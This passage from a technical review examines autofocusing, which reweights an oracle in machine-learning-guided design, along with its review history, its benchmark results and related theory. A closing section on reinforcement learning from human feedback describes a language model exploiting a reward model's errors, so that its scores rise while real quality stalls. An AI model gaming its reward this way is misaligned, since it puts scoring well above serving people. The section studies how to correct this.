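The scoring rule may also be unfair to the fixed oracle. It selects the iteration with the highest predictions, and when the search has no trust region, that can be the iteration where the oracle overestimates most. A cautious designer might stop earlier and get better designs from the same fixed oracle, but the paper doesn't include this baseline.

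The reported accuracy has a similar weakness. Each oracle's rank correlation and error measure how well it predicted the designs from its own run, so they don't compare two oracles on the same designs.

The simulated training data and the search model are both Gaussian, so the density ratios are easy to compute and the model of the training distribution has the right form. Most real projects would not have these advantages. Real materials data may not be Gaussian, and the weights would then be less accurate.

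Fannjiang and Listgarten did not make or measure any material. A design in this experiment is a list of 60 summary numbers, not a chemical formula, and some lists correspond to no possible material. For example, the geometric mean of positive values can never exceed their ordinary mean, but a list drawn from a Gaussian can violate that rule. The tree model still returns a temperature for such a list.

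The tree model would also return a critical temperature for a material that doesn't superconduct at all. Hamidieh warns that the original model predicts critical temperatures only for superconductors and cannot tell whether a material is one. Even the best autofocused designs average about 120 K, below the 138.3 K that the tree model assigns to the best material in the dataset. The experiment shows that a search can recover some of the high temperatures withheld from its data, but not that it can exceed the temperatures already known.

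### How review changed the evidence

The reviewed version used only 10 features. The reviewer who asked for a larger oracle also objected that the most thorough experiment was one-dimensional. The same reviewer thought both experiments seemed to test interpolation, with designs in sparse parts of the training region rather than outside it.

In their reply, Fannjiang and Listgarten reported new CbAS runs with 60 features. Autofocusing raised the median from 44.7 to 52.0 K and the maximum from 96.0 to 103.4 K. The gain in the median is less than a third of the gain they later published for 60 features. Their networks had two hidden layers in the early version and five in the published one, which may explain part of the difference.

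Fannjiang and Listgarten answered the objection about interpolation by saying that the search did extrapolate, because it found temperatures above any in the training data. CbAS beat the best training label 28 times as often as random draws from the training distribution did, and 65 times as often with autofocusing. This only partly answers the objection, which was about the inputs, because a design can have a higher temperature than any training material and still lie among those materials. They also pointed out that the low effective sample sizes showed that the search model had moved far from the training distribution.

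Another reviewer noted that CbAS and DbAS were originally methods for designing sequences, and wondered whether the choice of a continuous problem meant that autofocusing was not ready for discrete ones. Fannjiang and Listgarten replied with a preliminary test on the protein problem from the CbAS paper, though their published paper has no protein experiment. Autofocusing raised the best design's score under the simulated ground truth from 3.37 to 3.39, and the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.83. Both differences were statistically significant, but the 0.02 gain in score is very small. The fixed oracle already ranked the candidates fairly well, so there may have been little left to correct.

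The reviewer who had asked for more dimensions welcomed the 60-feature runs, which were another reason for raising the paper's score. The reviewer concerned about discrete design left the score unchanged, writing that a "single empirical experiment" made the paper's potential less convincing, especially for the discrete problems that motivate much of it, but still strongly supported acceptance. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and the meta-review called it "thoughtful and innovative" and "a strong neurips contribution", without mentioning the doubts about the experiments.

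The paper's first author later wrote in her doctoral dissertation, *Toward Trustworthy Scientific Inquiry and Design with Machine Learning* (Wong-Fannjiang, 2023), that the work "felt unsatisfying for a few reasons". One was that researchers had put far more effort into inventing design methods than into assessing how likely any of them was to work, even though making and testing the designed proteins is expensive.

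## Later tests and uses of the idea

Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad outside test of autofocusing in *Design-Bench*, a set of eight design tasks with a common scoring procedure. Each method gets a fixed dataset, which in most tasks leaves out the best known designs, and proposes 128 new designs. Its score is the highest ground-truth value among the 128, averaged over eight runs. Scores are scaled so that the worst design in the full dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1. The table gives the scores with their standard deviations.

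| Task | Best training design | CbAS | Autofocused CbAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.927 ± 0.051 | 0.910 ± 0.044 |
| DNA sequence, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.651 ± 0.060 | 0.630 ± 0.045 |
| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.473 ± 0.264 | 0.249 ± 0.305 |
| Neural network architecture | 0.436 | 0.683 ± 0.079 | 0.506 ± 0.074 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.503 ± 0.069 | 0.421 ± 0.045 |
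| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.876 ± 0.031 | 0.882 ± 0.045 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.892 ± 0.008 | 0.906 ± 0.006 |
| Controller of the Hopper robot | 1.0 | 0.141 ± 0.012 | 0.137 ± 0.005 |

Autofocused CbAS scored below plain CbAS on six tasks and above it on two. Five of the eight differences are smaller than either method's standard deviation. In the other three, autofocusing did worse on network architectures and superconductors and better on D'Kitty. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p-values below 0.002 for architectures and D'Kitty. For superconductors, p is about 0.015, which is not significant after correcting for eight comparisons.

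Trabucco and colleagues nevertheless call both methods "very successful". This is fair in one respect, since each method found a design better than any in its training data on six of the eight tasks. But Trabucco and colleagues also found that plain gradient ascent on a learned model, with no trust region, was competitive with more complex methods on four tasks.

They had also tried the fluorescent protein problem from the CbAS paper, but dropped it because it did not distinguish the methods. Both forms of CbAS scored 0.865. Fannjiang and Listgarten's preliminary protein test had also shown a negligible gain in the best design.

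### Why the superconductor result reversed

The best autofocused superconductor averaged about 78 K, and the best from plain CbAS averaged about 93 K. In the 2020 paper, autofocusing had raised the maximum by 16 K. The two experiments start from the same database but differ in almost everything else.

Nobody could convert the 60 derived features in the 2020 experiment back into a material that a laboratory could make. Trabucco and colleagues therefore described each material by 86 numbers, which count the atoms of each chemical element in its formula. They also trained on real materials and measured temperatures, whereas Fannjiang and Listgarten had drawn their training designs from a Gaussian. Most of the 86 numbers are zero for any material, so a Gaussian would fit these data poorly.

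The benchmark's version of CbAS uses a variational autoencoder as its search model, so the importance weights, which are density ratios, are only approximate. Plain CbAS uses these weights to refit the search model, and autofocusing adds a second set to retrain the oracle, so errors in the densities can affect the autofocused version twice. This is a plausible reason for the reversal, but the benchmark has no experiment that isolates it.

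Trabucco and colleagues warn that retraining can diverge when the weights are very large or very small. Their retraining formula doesn't flatten the weights. They suggest checking that the oracle's rank correlation on held-out data stays high, for example above 0.9. If the held-out designs come from the training distribution, this check works against the purpose of the method, because a reweighted oracle is supposed to give up some accuracy there.

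The scoring rule may also matter. When scored by the median of the 128 designs instead of the maximum, autofocusing was ahead on superconductors, with 0.131 against 0.111, but behind on the other six tasks with published medians. One would expect a narrower search to produce a higher median and a lower maximum. But both superconductor medians are poor, corresponding to about 24 K and 21 K, while the best training material is at about 74 K.

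Trabucco and colleagues say that their scores for all methods differ from those in earlier papers because they standardized the datasets. That doesn't explain why autofocusing did worse than plain CbAS.

The gap between plain and autofocused CbAS may also be less reliable than it looks. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 methods and lists plain CbAS at 0.421 on superconductors, the same score the autofocused version got in 2022. The number comes from an earlier paper that followed the same protocol. Plain CbAS's score fell by 0.082 between the two sets of runs, as much as the whole gap, while gradient ascent's changed by only 0.008.

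### Where the method stands among current approaches

Recent comparisons tend to leave out autofocused CbAS. Two include only the plain version, which has an average rank of 16.7 out of 25 in Qian and colleagues' comparison and 12.5 out of 22 in *ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) includes neither version. Autofocusing therefore has no rank among the newest methods, and the 2022 scores remain the best guide to how it compares.

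Such ranks also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Dao and colleagues left out the superconductor task because earlier work had found its simulated ground truth noisy and inaccurate. Their method, which learns to transform poor designs into good ones, had an average rank of 1.25 on the four tasks they kept. When Qian and colleagues ran it on five tasks including superconductors, its average rank was 7.1 out of 25, and on superconductors it did worse than gradient ascent.

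Kim and colleagues divide the field into surrogate modelling, for making the predictive model reliable away from the data, and generative modelling, for producing good designs. They cite the 2020 paper as an example of how the two can complement each other. In autofocusing, the oracle is the surrogate and the search model is the generative part. The search model's density determines how the designer retrains the oracle.

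Other methods deal with an unreliable oracle in different ways:

- Conservative objective models penalize high predictions away from the data during training, so the search has less reason to go there. Autofocusing has no such penalty, and its oracle can still be too optimistic.
- Learning to rank trains the oracle to put designs in the right order without having to predict their values. This is enough for choosing between them.
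- Model inversion networks learn to produce designs from a requested score, so they don't need to climb an oracle's predictions.

In the comparison by Qian and colleagues, learning to rank had an average rank of 4.8, compared with 10.3 for conservative models and 14.0 for model inversion networks. A designer could combine some of these ideas with autofocusing, for instance by applying importance weights to a ranking loss.

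### What theory now says about offline design

Fannjiang and Listgarten's premise was that an oracle should be accurate where the search goes. Qian and colleagues, who don't cite the 2020 paper, prove results that support this premise for several other search algorithms.

They begin with a negative result. A class of functions is learnable in the usual sense, called probably approximately correct (PAC), if a reasonable amount of data almost always yields a model with a small average error on the training distribution. Balkanski and Singer had shown earlier that this isn't enough for design. They constructed convex functions with values between 0 and 1 that are PAC learnable and easy to minimize with queries. Yet no algorithm given only a reasonable number of samples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. The samples are enough to predict the value almost everywhere else,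 but not to locate the minimum. This limit also applies to autofocusing, which uses the same samples with different weights.

Qian and colleagues then propose a different requirement, algorithm-dependent learnability. The model only has to be accurate at the designs that the search algorithm evaluates while it runs on that model. Formally, with high probability,

$$(1-\beta)\,f(x)\;\le\;\tilde f(x)\;\le\;(1+\beta)\,f(x)$$

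for every such design x, where f is the true function, f̃ is the learned one and β is the permitted relative error.

One of their theorems concerns greedy selection, which means choosing a limited number of items one at a time and always taking the one that adds the most. It applies when each item adds less the more one already has, as when placing ten sensors to cover as large an area as possible. With exact values, the greedy method guarantees at least 65% of the best possible coverage. Their formula lowers the guarantee to 59% if the model's values are within 1% of the truth throughout, and to 30% if they are within 10%, because small errors can accumulate over the ten choices.

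They prove similar results for a local search and for gradient descent on convex functions, with the gradient descent result requiring accurate gradients instead of accurate values. None of the theorems covers an EDA such as CbAS. The theorems also assume accuracy at every design the algorithm evaluates, whereas autofocusing is meant to reduce an average error and can leave large errors at individual designs. They therefore support the aim of autofocusing but don't show that reweighting achieves it.

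### From retraining the oracle to measuring its errors

Fannjiang later studied how to tell whether a design method is likely to work, a problem she raised in her dissertation. In *Conformal Prediction under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022), she, Listgarten and three co-authors leave the oracle unchanged and put error bounds on its predictions. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on labelled examples to construct a set of values that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The standard version assumes that new inputs resemble the labelled ones. Designs don't resemble them, and they also depend on the training data through the oracle, which is the "feedback" in the title. The 2022 method corrects for this by weighting the examples. The weights help to measure the oracle's error, whereas autofocusing uses weights to reduce it.

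In *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (2025), Fannjiang and Ji Won Park proposed a method for choosing among design algorithms. The designer first defines success, for example that at least a tenth of the designs exceed some threshold. The method then uses predictions and held-out measurements to select algorithms that will meet this criterion with high probability, or selects none if it finds no suitable one. The guarantee requires the density ratios between the designs and the labelled data to be known, so the method, like autofocusing, is easier to apply when the designer can compute the search model's density.

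### Reweighting a language model's reward model

Language models provide such densities because they assign a probability to every possible reply. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses these probabilities to retrain a reward model in much the same way as autofocusing retrains an oracle.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a language model trained to imitate example replies. The model produces pairs of replies to each prompt, and people choose the better reply in each pair. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. As the replies become less like those in the original pairs, the reward model becomes less accurate, so its scores keep rising while the quality of the replies stagnates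 or falls.

In the terms of the 2020 paper, a reply is a design and the reward model is the oracle. The language model in training is the search model, and its initial version supplies the training distribution. Since each labelled example has two replies, its importance weight is a product of two ratios:

$$w=\frac{\pi_t(a_1\mid s)\;\pi_t(a_2\mid s)}{\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\;\pi_1(a_2\mid s)}$$

Here s is the prompt, a₁ and a₂ are the replies, π₁ is the initial language model, and π_t is the current one. People's preferences between two given replies don't change, so they cancel out of the weight, as the labels do in autofocusing.

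Retraining the reward model after every update would be too expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead work in stages:

1. Train the language model against the current reward model on 100,000 generated replies.
2. Compute the weights of the original pairs under the new language model, and retrain the reward model with them.
3. Start the next stage from the new language model, and penalize it for moving away from this version instead of the initial one.

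The last step differs from autofocused CbAS, whose trust region stays around the original training distribution. Here the trust region moves with the search.

They tested the method on summarization and on short chatbot requests. A larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, stood in for human judges, much as the tree model did for the laboratory in the superconductor experiment. The table shows how often this reward model rated a model's reply above a reference reply. The last column gives results for three stages, or two retrainings.

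| Task | Language model | Standard reinforcement learning (%) | Best existing method tested (%) | With reweighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 64.8 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

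The gains are large for summaries and small for the chatbot task. Only the first row averages several runs. It averages three, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for standard reinforcement learning and 1.7 with reweighting. In another summarization test, the language model GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of the improvement may come from moving the trust region rather than from the weights. In a separate comparison on summaries, with one run per variant, standard reinforcement learning reached 59.6%. Moving the trust region while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Moving the trust region alone thus accounts for about 8 of the 12 points gained by the three-stage version, and the two-stage version's additional 1.1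 points are few enough to be chance.

The weights in these experiments are also almost equal, because Ackermann and colleagues flatten them with an exponent of 0.001. If the language model makes each of the 30 tokens (words or parts of words) in a reply 20% more likely, the probability ratio for that reply is about 237. Their exponent reduces this to about 1.005, while Fannjiang and Listgarten's exponent of 0.2 would have reduced it to about 3.

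With weights this close to equal, retraining could also help because a new reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, so the language model can't keep exploiting the old ones. Retraining with exactly equal weights would test this, but the main ablations don't include it.

The clearest evidence that the weights themselves help comes from a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions, a reward model with only four hidden units, and no flattening. Standard training stagnated, while the reweighted version came close to the best possible reward in three stages. A network this small can't fit the whole reward function, which is when importance weights should help most.

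Ackermann and colleagues don't cite the 2020 paper. They credit the weighting to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 work on covariate shift, so the resemblance isn't evidence that autofocusing influenced their method.
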